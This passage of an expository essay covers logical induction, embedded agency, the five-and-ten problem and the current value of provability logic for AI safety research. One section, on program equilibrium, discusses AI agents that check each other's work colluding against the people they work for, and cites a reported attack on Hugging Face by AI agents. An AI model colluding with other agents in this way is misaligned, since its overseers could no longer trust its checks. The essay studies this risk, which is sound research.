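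2. **Cap their losses.** For each trader and each whole number b, the construction makes a version with a budget of b dollars. This version scales down its orders whenever they could take its losses beyond b. If the original trader's losses always stay below b, the two trade identically.
3. **Combine them.** The version of trader k with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b), and the weighted orders are added together into those of a single *trading firm*. Since the version can lose at most b dollars, all the weighted losses together come to at most $2. So if any trader in the list exploits the market, its gains eventually outweigh the others' losses, and the firm exploits the market too.
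4. **Set the day's prices.** Start with any prices for the sentences that the firm might trade that day. Raise each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or lower it by the number it would sell, but keep it between $0 and $1. Because the firm's orders are continuous, so is this adjustment, and Brouwer's theorem gives prices that it leaves unchanged.

At these prices, the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0. Neither can make a profit.

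The exact prices may not be fractions, so a program searches for fractions close enough to them that the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Over all days, its gains add up to at most $1. The firm therefore doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader in the list.

### What follows from the criterion

Most of the proofs show that a logical inductor's prices must have some desirable property because a trader could otherwise profit repeatedly from its absence.

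**Convergence.** The price of every sentence settles towards a limit:

Pₙ(φ) → P∞(φ)

Each sentence's price converges, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the ordinary rules of probability, so theorems end at 1 and refutable sentences at 0. A sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute ends strictly between them. If its price fell towards 0, a trader with $1 could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on. The trader would collect endlessly many shares, and no theorem would ever rule out that each is worth $1.

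The price of Con therefore never approaches 1, even though Con is true. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of at most f(n) symbols ends in 0 = 1" does approach 1.

**Learning provable patterns.** Suppose a polynomial-time program can write out a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, all of which are theorems. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1

This holds even if the proofs are so long that the search publishes φₙ long after day n. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this for all inputs. PA can still prove it for each input n, with a proof that traces the program's run on n. The market comes to price the claim about input n near $1 by day n, possibly long before the run could finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved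 formulas after checking enough of them.

Sometimes no efficient method can predict which sentences in a sequence are true. If the digits of π at certain very distant positions are unpredictable in this sense, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the nth of these digits is a 7" approaches 10% as n grows.

**Calibration.** Consider a sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write out and that PA can each prove or refute. Pick out those whose price on their own day was between a and b. Roughly, if there are infinitely many of them and the share of true ones settles down, then

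a ≤ limit of (number true ÷ number picked out) ≤ b

The share of true sentences need not converge. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a different unpredictable digit of π decides whether the sentences in each block are all true or all false. The right price is 50 cents throughout. But each block contains about 90% of all the sentences so far, so the share of true ones is above 90% after a true block and below 10% after a false one. A reasoner with the right prices would therefore look badly calibrated most of the time.

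**Self-trust.** Today's probability for φ, given that a later price will be above p, is itself at least about p:

Pₙ(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

This is a graded counterpart of "if □φ, then φ", a step that the Löbian obstacle prevents proof-based agents from taking. Taken literally, the formula fails for some self-referential sentences. For example, if φ states that its own later price will be at most p, then a later price above p makes φ false. The actual theorem replaces "above p" with a condition that takes effect gradually as the price passes p.

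**Sentences about their own price.** Let χₙ be true if and only if its price on day n is below p. Then

Pₙ(χₙ) → p

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80%, which makes the claim false. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it above or below that.

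Logical inductors can also predict observations. We can represent the bits of a sequence by adding new symbols b₁, b₂ and so on, about which PA has no axioms. For some constant C > 0, the limiting probability of every string x is at least C × M(x), where M is Solomonoff's prior. The reverse is not true, because the limiting probability of the set of all complete, consistent extensions of PA is positive, while Solomonoff's prior gives that set probability zero.

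### What the criterion does not provide

None of these results specifies a day by which it will hold. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if we set every price to 0 on day 23, or replaced its first trillion days of prices with nonsense. The criterion therefore places no limit on how wrong the prices may be on any given day.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it tries lists of prices one after another, and checks each list against every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm might trade. Thirty sentences have more than a billion combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds that how the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent. A price depends on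 the combined orders of a great many traders, so there may be no reason for it that anyone could follow.

Limiting traders to polynomial time matters less than it seems. The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that the prices from certain widely spaced days alone form a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders can't exploit.

Logical induction also lacks a theory of action. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could use the price of "the opponent cooperates" where FairBot would need a proof. But the theorems concern long sequences of sentences, so they guarantee nothing about the price for a single opponent on a given day. They also don't determine which questions the agent should spend its computing time on.

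Logical induction can also fail to guide an agent that asks what would happen if it acted differently. We can calculate the probability of φ given ψ by dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ, capped at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional prices form a logical inductor for PA plus ψ. Suppose the agent will defect, and ψ is "the agent cooperates". If PA can refute ψ, then PA plus ψ is inconsistent. Once the contradiction appears, no truth assignment agrees with the published theorems, so a trader's gains can't be judged. Any prices then satisfy the criterion, which leaves the agent with no guidance about cooperating.

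### The limits on computable probabilities

A logical inductor also fails to make a generalization that many people would want. It comes to assign a probability near 1 to each statement of the form "no proof of at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1", but its probability for the statement that this holds for every n stays below 1. *Gaifman's condition* rules this out by requiring the probability of "every number has property A" to be the limit of the probabilities that the first n numbers all have it.

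*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows how Gaifman's condition conflicts with computability. It starts from two demands that Hilary Putnam made of any logic of induction. The language should be able to express scientific hypotheses, which requires at least arithmetic, and the probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. A 1982 framework by Gaifman and Marc Snir satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. But if a formula of arithmetic could define these probabilities, then "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The probabilities therefore lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy, and no program can approximate them in the limit.

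Gaifman and Snir avoided the problem by requiring probabilities to be definable only for simple sentences about observations. Mercier and colleagues reply that this removes the reason for including arithmetic. They prefer to base probabilities on what PA can prove, without assuming that the ordinary numbers are the only ones. Some probabilities of this kind are definable in arithmetic, but none is computable.

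Gödel's first theorem implies that no program can calculate coherent probabilities for all sentences to arbitrary precision. If one could, we could go through the sentences in order and add each sentence or its negation to PA, choosing one that the program shows to have positive probability together with everything added so far. The result would be a complete, consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can recognise, which the theorem rules out.

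Logical induction is still subject to these limits. Its daily prices are computable but not fully coherent, and they converge to coherent prices that are only limit computable. It adds a standard for the daily prices, which the limits alone don't provide.

### Estimating from given arguments

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach to unproved mathematics. Whereas a logical inductor learns from which past sentences turned out to be true, a *heuristic estimator* would base its estimate on arguments supplied to it, much as a proof checker verifies a proof without having to find it.

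Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the estimator should count each as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, and return 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first of the twenty digits is 5 should change the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 should bring it back to 90. With proofs of all twenty, the estimate should equal the true sum, 78. Each estimate comes with the reasons for it, unlike a market price.

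No general algorithm of this kind exists yet, so Christiano and colleagues ask what one should satisfy. Their main principle is that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y from a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a part of Π, one version of the principle is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Before it receives the proof about √101, for instance, the estimator should expect its later estimate to equal its present estimate of 90. Similarly, in the long run, a logical inductor's current price approaches its current expectation of a later price.

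The equation is a weak test, because an algorithm could pass it by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider a test that doesn't involve such questions. It requires the algorithm's errors over a given range of problems to be uncorrelated with a few chosen predictors. They prove that, for the average product of several related, normally distributed quantities, calculating an estimate that passes this test as a weighted sum of the predictors is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Approximate versions are feasible under some assumptions about the predictors, but the general case is open.

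## What do informal accounts of embedded agency leave out?

Many newcomers first meet these problems in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which contains very little logic. It collects a series of cartoon-illustrated posts that first appeared online in autumn 2018. Soares's research guide has recommended it since March 2019 as the introduction to MIRI's work on agent foundations.

The text compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than it, made of the same stuff and able to alter herself. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, and nobody has an equally good one for agents like Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant divide what is missing into four problems:

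- **Decision theory:** how Emmy can compare actions when she will take only one of them and may be able to work out which.
- **Embedded world-models:** how she can represent a world that is bigger than she is and contains her.
- **Robust delegation:** how she can build, or grow into, a smarter agent that still pursues her goals.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how she can keep her own parts from working against her.

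"Embedded Agency" contains little mathematics beyond AIXI's formula, Bayes' rule, a one-line statement of Löb's theorem and two short programs. Demski and Garrabrant call it an informal survey. They present the problems as puzzles about what agency is, and say they aren't predicting particular failures in future AI systems.

### The claims and the theorems behind them

| Informal claim | Theorem or construction | What the informal version leaves out |
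|---|---|---|
| No map of a road can be right if the builders see it and build something else. | Kleene's recursion theorem, which gives a program that does the opposite of what a predictor outputs | The predictor must be computable and commit to a definite answer. A probability can often be right. |
| An agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains it. | **No theorem** | A program can contain a full description of itself. |
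| Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent. | Löb's theorem | "Trust" means proving "if □φ, then φ" for every φ. An agent can still approve successors with weaker theories, and agents that use probabilities may escape. |
| No computable probabilities are consistent with a rich enough theory. | Gödel's first incompleteness theorem | The theory must be consistent, with axioms a program can recognise. The probabilities must cover every sentence and be fully coherent. |
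| Good mathematical beliefs are those that nobody can exploit with quickly computable bets. | Logical induction | Bets must vary continuously with prices, and the guarantees come with no deadline. |
| Reflective oracles let agents give some probability to each other's true behaviour. | Kakutani's theorem, and the class of strategies that programs with the oracle can carry out | All the agents must share one oracle. In an unknown game they may still never learn to play well. |
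| Testing a program can take uncomputably long to show that it is safe. | The Busy Beaver function outgrows every computable function | The testers can't read the code, and they demand certainty. |
| Agents that don't update by Bayes' rule tend to fight their future selves. | **No theorem** for "tend to" | Dutch book arguments show that some set of bets would cost them money, not that anyone will offer it. |
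| A powerful search tends to turn up optimizers with goals of their own. | **No theorem** | The support is an analogy with evolution, which produced humans. |

Demski and Garrabrant support the second claim by saying that a complete self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. This doesn't follow, because a quine stores only a template and rebuilds the rest. They come close to the same point later, when they note that a small agent might know the true physics and starting conditions of its world but be unable to work out most of the consequences. In a world with a short description, the agent lacks computing time, not storage.

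Vanessa Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesianism is a formal response to the problem of a world that fits none of the agent's hypotheses. On the interview podcast AXRP (2021), she described this problem as a special case of a more general failure of realizability, which her theory addresses. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis may leave parts of the world unspecified, and the agent prepares for the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

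To expand on the row about testing, suppose we want a program that prints only 1s, and all we can do is watch it run. Let BB(L) be the longest time that any program of length L takes to print its first 0, counting only programs that ever print one. As with the halting problem, no program can calculate a waiting time of at least BB(L) for every L.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the average wait is also uncomputably long, even if only one program of each length is a hard case, because dividing BB(L) by the number of programs hardly reduces it. But in that example every other bad program can be detected early, so a modest test misses only one program in 2ᴸ. If we chose the program at random, we could be confident in the test's result, though not certain of it. The danger is that a search for programs that pass the test may not select them at random.

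### The agent that takes five dollars

An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and cares only about money. Here are the programs for the agent, A, and its universe, U, in a version close to Demski and Garrabrant's. Each can refer to the other's code.

```
U():  return A()

A():  search all proofs of at most k characters for one that shows
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
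        for some x greater than y
      if the search finds one, return 5
      otherwise, return 10
```

The agent takes $10 unless it finds a proof that $5 is better. If k is large enough, it takes $5, even though such a proof seems impossible because the universe pays out whatever the agent takes. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof of at most k characters.
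2. Then the search succeeds, so A() = 5.
3. U returns what A returns, so U() = 5. The first half of P is true.
4. Since A() = 5, the statement "A() = 10" is false. "If A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true too.
5. PA can carry out lines 1 to 4 by inspecting the two programs, so it proves "if □ₖP, then P" for every k.
6. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved, P has a proof of at most k characters once k is above some threshold.
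7. The agent finds a proof that $5 is better and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof contains no mistake, and P is true. PA also proves that if the agent takes $10, it gets $10. Both conditionals hold because the agent doesn't take $10. A longer search makes the result worse, because with a small k the agent would have found nothing and taken $10.

As with the program DIMCID, the problem is that the purely logical "if" doesn't describe what the agent would get if it took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a false statement implies everything, but only in one sentence, and shorter retellings are less clear about it. LessWrong's entry on *spurious counterfactuals* argues that if I fully believed that I go left, I would go left, and so by Löb's theorem I do. This confuses belief with proof, and it leaves out the program that has to search for proofs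 and act on what it finds.

### The order of the search

The agent above looks only for reasons to take $5, and Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" by setting it up this way. A fairer agent would evaluate both actions and take the better one. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out what such an agent does.

For each action, the agent tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order. It asks a halting oracle whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff" and records the first payoff for which the answer is yes. Then it takes the action with the higher recorded payoff, or the $10 if the two are equal. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, PA also proves every such conditional about that action, so the agent records whichever payoff it tests first.

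Suppose it tests 0 first for the $10 note and 5 first for the $5 note.

1. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take $10, the agent records 0 for taking $10.
2. It records 5 for taking $5, which PA can prove from the universe's code.
3. So it takes $5, and therefore doesn't take $10.
4. PA has now proved that if "the agent doesn't take $10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it, and the agent takes $5.

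If the agent tests 10 first for the $10 note, it records 10 in line 1 and the argument fails at line 3. Possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10 give nine combinations of first tests. Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes $5 in two of them, when it tests 0 first for the $10 note and either 5 or 10 first for the $5 note. If it tests 0 first for both, it takes $10, but partly because a spurious proof leads it to record 0 for taking $5.

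*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* raises the suspicion that the argument conflates "P is provable" with "the agent finds a proof of P". These are different claims, and something has to connect them. The oracle and the known order connect them in Benson-Tilsen's version, and Critch's theorem does so in the version with a length limit.

Trying short proofs first isn't a reliable remedy. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, imagines a universe that performs a long calculation before rewarding the better action. The agent may find a spurious proof before a genuine one, because a genuine proof has to follow that calculation, while a spurious proof can skip it by showing that the agent never takes that action.

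### Playing chicken with the universe

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) describes a repair that he and Vladimir Nesov devised, in which the agent follows three rules.

1. If PA proves that you don't take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves you get if you take it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose PA proved that taking $10 pays nothing. PA also proves that taking $10 pays $10, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take $10. By the first rule, the agent would then do something that PA proves it doesn't do. If PA is sound, this can't happen, so the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes $10. The post first claimed that the agent's act would make the theory inconsistent. Slepnev corrected this after a reader pointed out that the act would only make the theory unsound.

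Testing the highest possible payoff first for every action has the same effect. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best result in every universe of this kind. The agent in *From halting oracles to modal logic* likewise first looks for an action that provably leads to the best outcome. If it finds one, it takes it, so the conditional isn't vacuous.

Some agents don't need the repair. Fallenstein notes in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that an agent satisfied with any payoff above a fixed level needs a proof only about the action it takes. The problem returns if the agent has a default action and takes a different one only when that is provably better, because it then relies on a conditional about the default action, which it doesn't take.

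The repair needs a halting oracle, which no real program has. Benson-Tilsen also finds it unattractive that the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge. He doesn't know whether an agent free to edit its code would keep the first rule. For agents that reason with probabilities, the natural version is to take any action that has probability 0. In Christiano and colleagues' framework, this may only raise the probability from 0 to something infinitely small.

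The repair also assumes that PA can prove the right payoff for each action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe where it can't. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and any other action yields 5. Suppose an agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Let p be "the agent takes action 1". Then p is equivalent to □(p → Con), and we can solve this equivalence on the chain of worlds.

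1. At world 0, every □ formula is true, so p is true.
2. At world 1, □(p → Con) requires p → Con to hold at world 0. But p is true there and Con is false, so p is false at world 1.
3. The same failure at world 0 makes p false at every later world.

So p is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", and PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5, although PA is consistent and action 1 would have given it 10. Adding the chicken rule doesn't change this, because PA could prove that the agent avoids action 1 only if it could prove its own consistency. In *Troll Bridge*, a similar argument keeps a proof-based agent from crossing a bridge that a troll would blow up if the agent's logic were inconsistent.

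Replacing proofs with market prices doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a trader that spends all its wealth on conditional bets about an agent's two actions. Its bets about the action the agent takes are accurate, but its bets about the other action can be absurd, because they are called off when the agent doesn't take it. The trader never loses money, so it can keep the agent away from the better action indefinitely.

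One attempted fix is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that the market can test those bets. Demski and Garrabrant object with the example of a job interview for a security guard. The interviewer can read applicants' source code and might overlook a rare, random theft, but would never hire an applicant who steals as a matter of policy. Learning from random thefts would therefore mislead the applicant about the consequences of stealing. Demski and Garrabrant don't prove a theorem here or give a general account of what the applicant should conclude instead.

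### What a reader of the informal account can do

Someone who has read only *Embedded Agency* can state all four problems, explain why AIXI doesn't solve them and follow most discussions of new proposals. The text also cites the formal work behind most of its technical claims, so they know where to look next.

An informal account doesn't equip a reader to check proposals. If a colleague suggests that the agent should test high payoffs first, a reader who knows only the informal story can't tell whether this helps, whereas someone who can use Löb's theorem can settle it in four lines. The informal reader also couldn't have caught Slepnev's slip, because catching it requires knowing that a consistent theory can prove something false.

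Readers may also apply a result too broadly. The text states the Löbian obstacle as a fact about agents that trust their own reasoning, so a reader could easily apply it to people or neural networks. The theorem doesn't cover them unless someone shows that they satisfy its conditions.

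## Is provability logic still worth learning?

Most of the proposals you can check with Löb's theorem date from around 2014, when researchers at MIRI modelled agents as programs that search for proofs. Few researchers have started from that model since, and the advice to newcomers has changed too.

### How MIRI's advice changed

Soares wrote MIRI's research guide for students who wanted to work there. In the 2015 version, everyone begins with set theory, probability, and computability and logic, for which four chapters of a textbook are enough. After that, readers choose one topic and study it in depth. Those who choose decision theory add provability logic, because MIRI's toy models "make heavy use" of it. Those who choose trust in successors add more first-order logic. Topology is optional.

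A note added in March 2019 gives different advice. It says that software engineers could apply to MIRI without knowing any of its research. It recommends that anyone interested in agent foundations start with *Embedded Agency*, use the older reading list to follow up particular topics, and try Scott Garrabrant's "Fixed Point Exercises" if they want problems to solve. A June 2022 note reports that MIRI was hiring less and had stopped running its workshops for newcomers. It refers readers to general guides on alignment research and to a contact at Redwood Research.

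The guide still includes the recommendation to learn provability logic, and neither note withdraws it. The 2022 note seems to reflect MIRI's hiring more than any judgement about mathematics. But since 2019, newcomers who follow the advice have encountered provability logic only after choosing a topic that uses it.

The 2019 note quotes two answers that Garrabrant gives when people ask what mathematics to study. He says he has found the introductory course in every subfield helpful and later courses much less so. He also tells people to "learn enough math to understand all fixed point theorems". He considers the answers very similar because fixed-point theorems appear throughout mathematics. His exercises have no direct connection to AI safety and require little more than first courses in logic, set theory, topology and computability. People can do them in any order. One reader who began the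 year with some programming and basic algebra and statistics reported being able to work through the logical induction paper before the year ended.

Garrabrant's two answers lead to different conclusions about provability logic. Students usually take it after a first course in logic, so by his first answer it should help less. But its central result is a fixed-point theorem, so by his second answer it belongs on the list. His advice also comes from his own experience, and someone who wants to study programs that read each other's code may need different courses.

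### Why researchers moved from proofs to probabilities

The guide's reason for using formal logic was always likely to become outdated. An agent that reasons about a smarter successor must be confident about the results of computations it can't carry out. In 2015 nobody had a working theory of this kind of uncertainty, so Soares called reasoning about proofs "the best available formalism". Logical induction provided one a year later.

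Demski gives a similar account of tiling, which researchers first studied in logic because logicians already had good tools for self-reference and probability theory had none. Reflective oracles then gave Bayesian agents a way to represent themselves, and logical induction did the same without an oracle. Demski's own recent theorems are about agents that maximize expected utility. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but he hopes to use Payor's lemma there instead of Löb's theorem. Readers of that work will need to know what □ means and how to use verification and chaining, but could manage without learning the self-referential sentence in Löb's proof.

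Logic is still needed alongside probabilities, however. Christiano and colleagues designed their probabilistic framework to avoid the paradoxes of self-reference, but Soares reports that Fallenstein later found it vulnerable to the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task forever because it always trusts its later self to do it. Finding faults like this requires working out what the agent can conclude about its own conclusions, which is the kind of question provability logic was built for.

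Other researchers study agents without any of this material. In his survey, Levine presents logic as one of several ways into AI safety and puts the question of what an agent is under probability and causality. The main theorem there, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, is that if an agent does well enough under a wide range of changes to its environment, someone who knows its goal can work out from its choices what it implicitly believes about that environment.

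For example, suppose an agent wants to cure a patient and must choose between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which of them can work. Treatment A cures with probability a when the variable is 1 and never otherwise, and treatment B cures with probability b when it is 0 and never otherwise. Experimenters set the variable to 1 with a probability α that they tell the agent, and then raise α slowly from 0. If the agent switches from B to A at α = 1/4, it must consider the treatments equally good at that point:

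¼ × a = ¾ × b

So the agent acts as if A is three times as effective as B in the cases where each can work. The proof of the general theorem repeats this trick for one part of the environment after another. It requires probability and some causal modelling, but no formal theory of arithmetic.

### A funder's doubts

In 2017 the head of technical AI safety research at the Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-maker that had asked reviewers to assess MIRI's papers, explained three reservations about this part of MIRI's work. He agreed that AIXI and Solomonoff induction are unsatisfactory accounts of how an AI system should reason, and that we should worry about building advanced systems without an account that gives us confidence in them.

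- **Application.** He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone to predict, explain or fix a problem in that system. AIXI was the most obvious candidate, and it didn't seem to have been applied to real systems.
- **Reception.** Few AI researchers strongly supported the work, including researchers who cared about the same risks.
- **Alternatives.** Training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of seemed more promising to him, and closer to existing AI research.

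He gave the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if it matured and little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for the alternatives. He still wanted some of the work to continue, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it.

He also considered an objection to his argument about reception. MIRI's decision theory had few advocates among professional philosophers either, yet he believed it was a significant advance. He attributed its reception to poor communication and social factors, but thought these were unlikely to explain the reception of the rest of MIRI's work, partly because he couldn't point to similar experts who had examined that work closely and rated it highly.

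MIRI replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using, and that the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes gave better examples of useful basic theory. It also said that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will be uncertain about the results of long computations. MIRI studied this logical uncertainty because understanding it should help with many kinds of failure at once, not to prevent one particular accident. This is a reasonable case for basic research, but it is hard to test, because no single failure would count against it.

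The reservation about application has held up best, at least for provability logic. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and neither they nor their developers choose actions by searching for proofs in PA. The nearest thing to the link he asked for comes from the AIXI tradition. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their idealized agents can serve as a model for AI agents built on large neural networks, since both predict their own actions and observations. So far, nobody has used this comparison to fix anything.

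### Proof-based agents in 2026

People outside MIRI now study proof-based agents, which weakens an older complaint that MIRI had invented the theory of modal agents and that new theorems came easily because nobody else studied it. Duclaux and colleagues, who work at universities and institutes in Zürich, Tübingen, Oxford and Toronto, took up the subject because of a recent worry that AI agents could collude. Developers increasingly rely on such agents to check one another's work. If each agent would gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither reported than if both did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating with each other means colluding against the people they work for. The paper cites reports on the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

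In the paper's game, each player picks one of eight programs, including FairBotₖ, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3, and the other player loses 1. In some equilibria both players always cooperate, and in all of these each player chooses FairBotₖ with a probability of at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria.

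Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that score well become more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. In some, only FairBotₖ survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and a version of tit-for-tat. These results assume one answer to the open question about short consistency proofs, on which the outcomes of two matches depend. With the opposite answer, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation.

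Real agents rarely see each other's full source code, so the paper also covers programs that receive only a probability distribution over what the opponent might be. Suppose each player could replace any program they choose with one that looks the same to the opponent and makes any move the player likes. Then the only equilibrium outcomes without randomization are those of the ordinary game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the experiments, giving the programs more information generally increased cooperation, except in narrow ranges where they had little information to begin with. A developer worried about collusion might therefore limit what the agents can learn about each other.

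A newcomer can read most of this without knowing Löb's theorem. The theorem about replacement programs contains no □, and the simulations require only a table of who cooperates with whom. But the table's entry for FairBotₖ against its copy comes from Löb's theorem, and cooperation in the simulations largely depends on that entry. Adding a ninth program to the table requires working out its matches, and if the program searches for proofs, this takes provability logic or something close to it.

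The revival is still small. It includes this paper, Berns's Lean library for modal agents, and Levine's survey, whose mathematics begins with two FairBots. Levine says supporters of simulation consider it more robust than the Löbian approach and "less mind-bending". The programs in all this work are far simpler than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and nobody has shown that those agents cooperated for similar reasons.

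### Using impossibility results to check proposals

A reader can also use a theorem to find out what a proposal must be giving up. Suppose a company claims that its automated reviewer accepts every update that really improves an AI system and rejects all others. Moser and colleagues prove that no such reviewer exists, and they list exactly what the proof assumes:

- The reviewer always finishes.
- The score depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written.
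- Some program scores higher than another.

If the company's claim is true, either at least one assumption fails or the reviewer doesn't have to handle every possible program. If the company scores each update within a time limit, the second assumption fails, because two programs can compute the same thing at different speeds. The claim may then be true of the time-limited score, and the next question is how closely that score tracks the one the company cares about.

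This check uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which belongs to computability theory. Löb's theorem is needed for proposals in which an agent acts on what it can prove about its own actions. DIMCID was one such program, and Duclaux and colleagues corrected its published result. A newcomer who understands the five-and-ten problem would have some chance of spotting the original error, since DIMCID and the agent in that problem rely on the same kind of misleading "if" statement.

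### What recent papers require

The table shows which tools current work uses, based only on the main results of ten research papers discussed in earlier sections. Nine of the papers are from 2025 or 2026, and the one by Wyeth and colleagues is from September 2024.

| Paper | To read the results | To follow the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Duclaux and colleagues | PA, proofs of limited length, program equilibrium | The bounded version of Löb's theorem, soundness, symmetry between the two moves |
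| Moser and colleagues | Programs that may never stop | Kleene's recursion theorem |
| Zhang and colleagues | Programs that refer to their own code | Kleene's recursion theorem, Rice's theorem |
| Mercier and colleagues | Probabilities on sentences, definability in arithmetic | Gödel's first theorem, Tarski's theorem |
| Demski and colleagues | Expected utility, updateless decision theory | Reasoning about expectations |
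| Wyeth and Hutter | AIXI, Solomonoff induction | Convergence of Solomonoff's mixture |
| Bauwens and Kuznetsov | Solomonoff induction | Bounds on prediction errors |
| Kusum | Solomonoff induction, reflective oracles | Comparing the losses of two predictors |
| Wyeth and colleagues | Limit computability, reflective oracles, Nash equilibrium | Convergence of Bayesian learning, Thompson sampling |
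| Meulemans and colleagues | Bayesian prediction, reflective oracles | Convergence of Bayesian learning, algorithmic information theory |

Only one of the ten papers requires Löb's theorem, and none requires GL or its diagrams. Three others rely on diagonal arguments or on Gödel's and Tarski's theorems. Five combine computability with probability, and the paper by Demski and colleagues uses no formal logic in its main theorems.

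These papers appear here because they bear on logic and computability, so work that uses neither is under-represented. A broader sample would probably contain an even smaller share of papers that need Löb's theorem. The column on proofs may also omit tools needed to read the papers in full, since Meulemans and colleagues alone devote more than sixty pages to proofs.

On this evidence, a newcomer who wants to read current work should learn computability and probability before provability logic. Someone who wants to work on cooperation between programs that read each other's code should start with Löb's theorem instead. GL is useful mainly for calculating how unbounded modal agents behave, because it can't express the proof-length limits in the newer work.

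### If AI systems write the proofs

Until recently, newcomers had good reason to practise proof technique, because nobody else would write the proofs for them. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' Lean library, including proofs of what happens when particular programs interact, so the library took only about two months to develop. Moser and colleagues also provide a Lean version of their three main theorems. A newcomer now has much less reason to become expert at long arguments that track the length of every proof.

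Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. Levine describes a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind.

This mistake is especially easy to make with provability. Under the altered definition of "provable" from the discussion of Gödel's second theorem, PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable. Lean would therefore accept a proof that "PA proves its own consistency", and every step would be correct. A reader who knows Gödel's second theorem would suspect the definition at once, and one who knows the derivability conditions could look for the condition that fails.

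AI systems may be able to help people spot such mistakes too. Duclaux and colleagues wrote the definitions and theorem statements themselves, but that doesn't mean an AI system couldn't have. Whoever asks for a proof will still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant, even if an AI system has drafted and explained it.

Learning to read such statements may be hard without proving a few. The puzzle under Yudkowsky's cartoon guide misled readers who knew what Löb's theorem states, and those who solved it had gone through the proof line by line.
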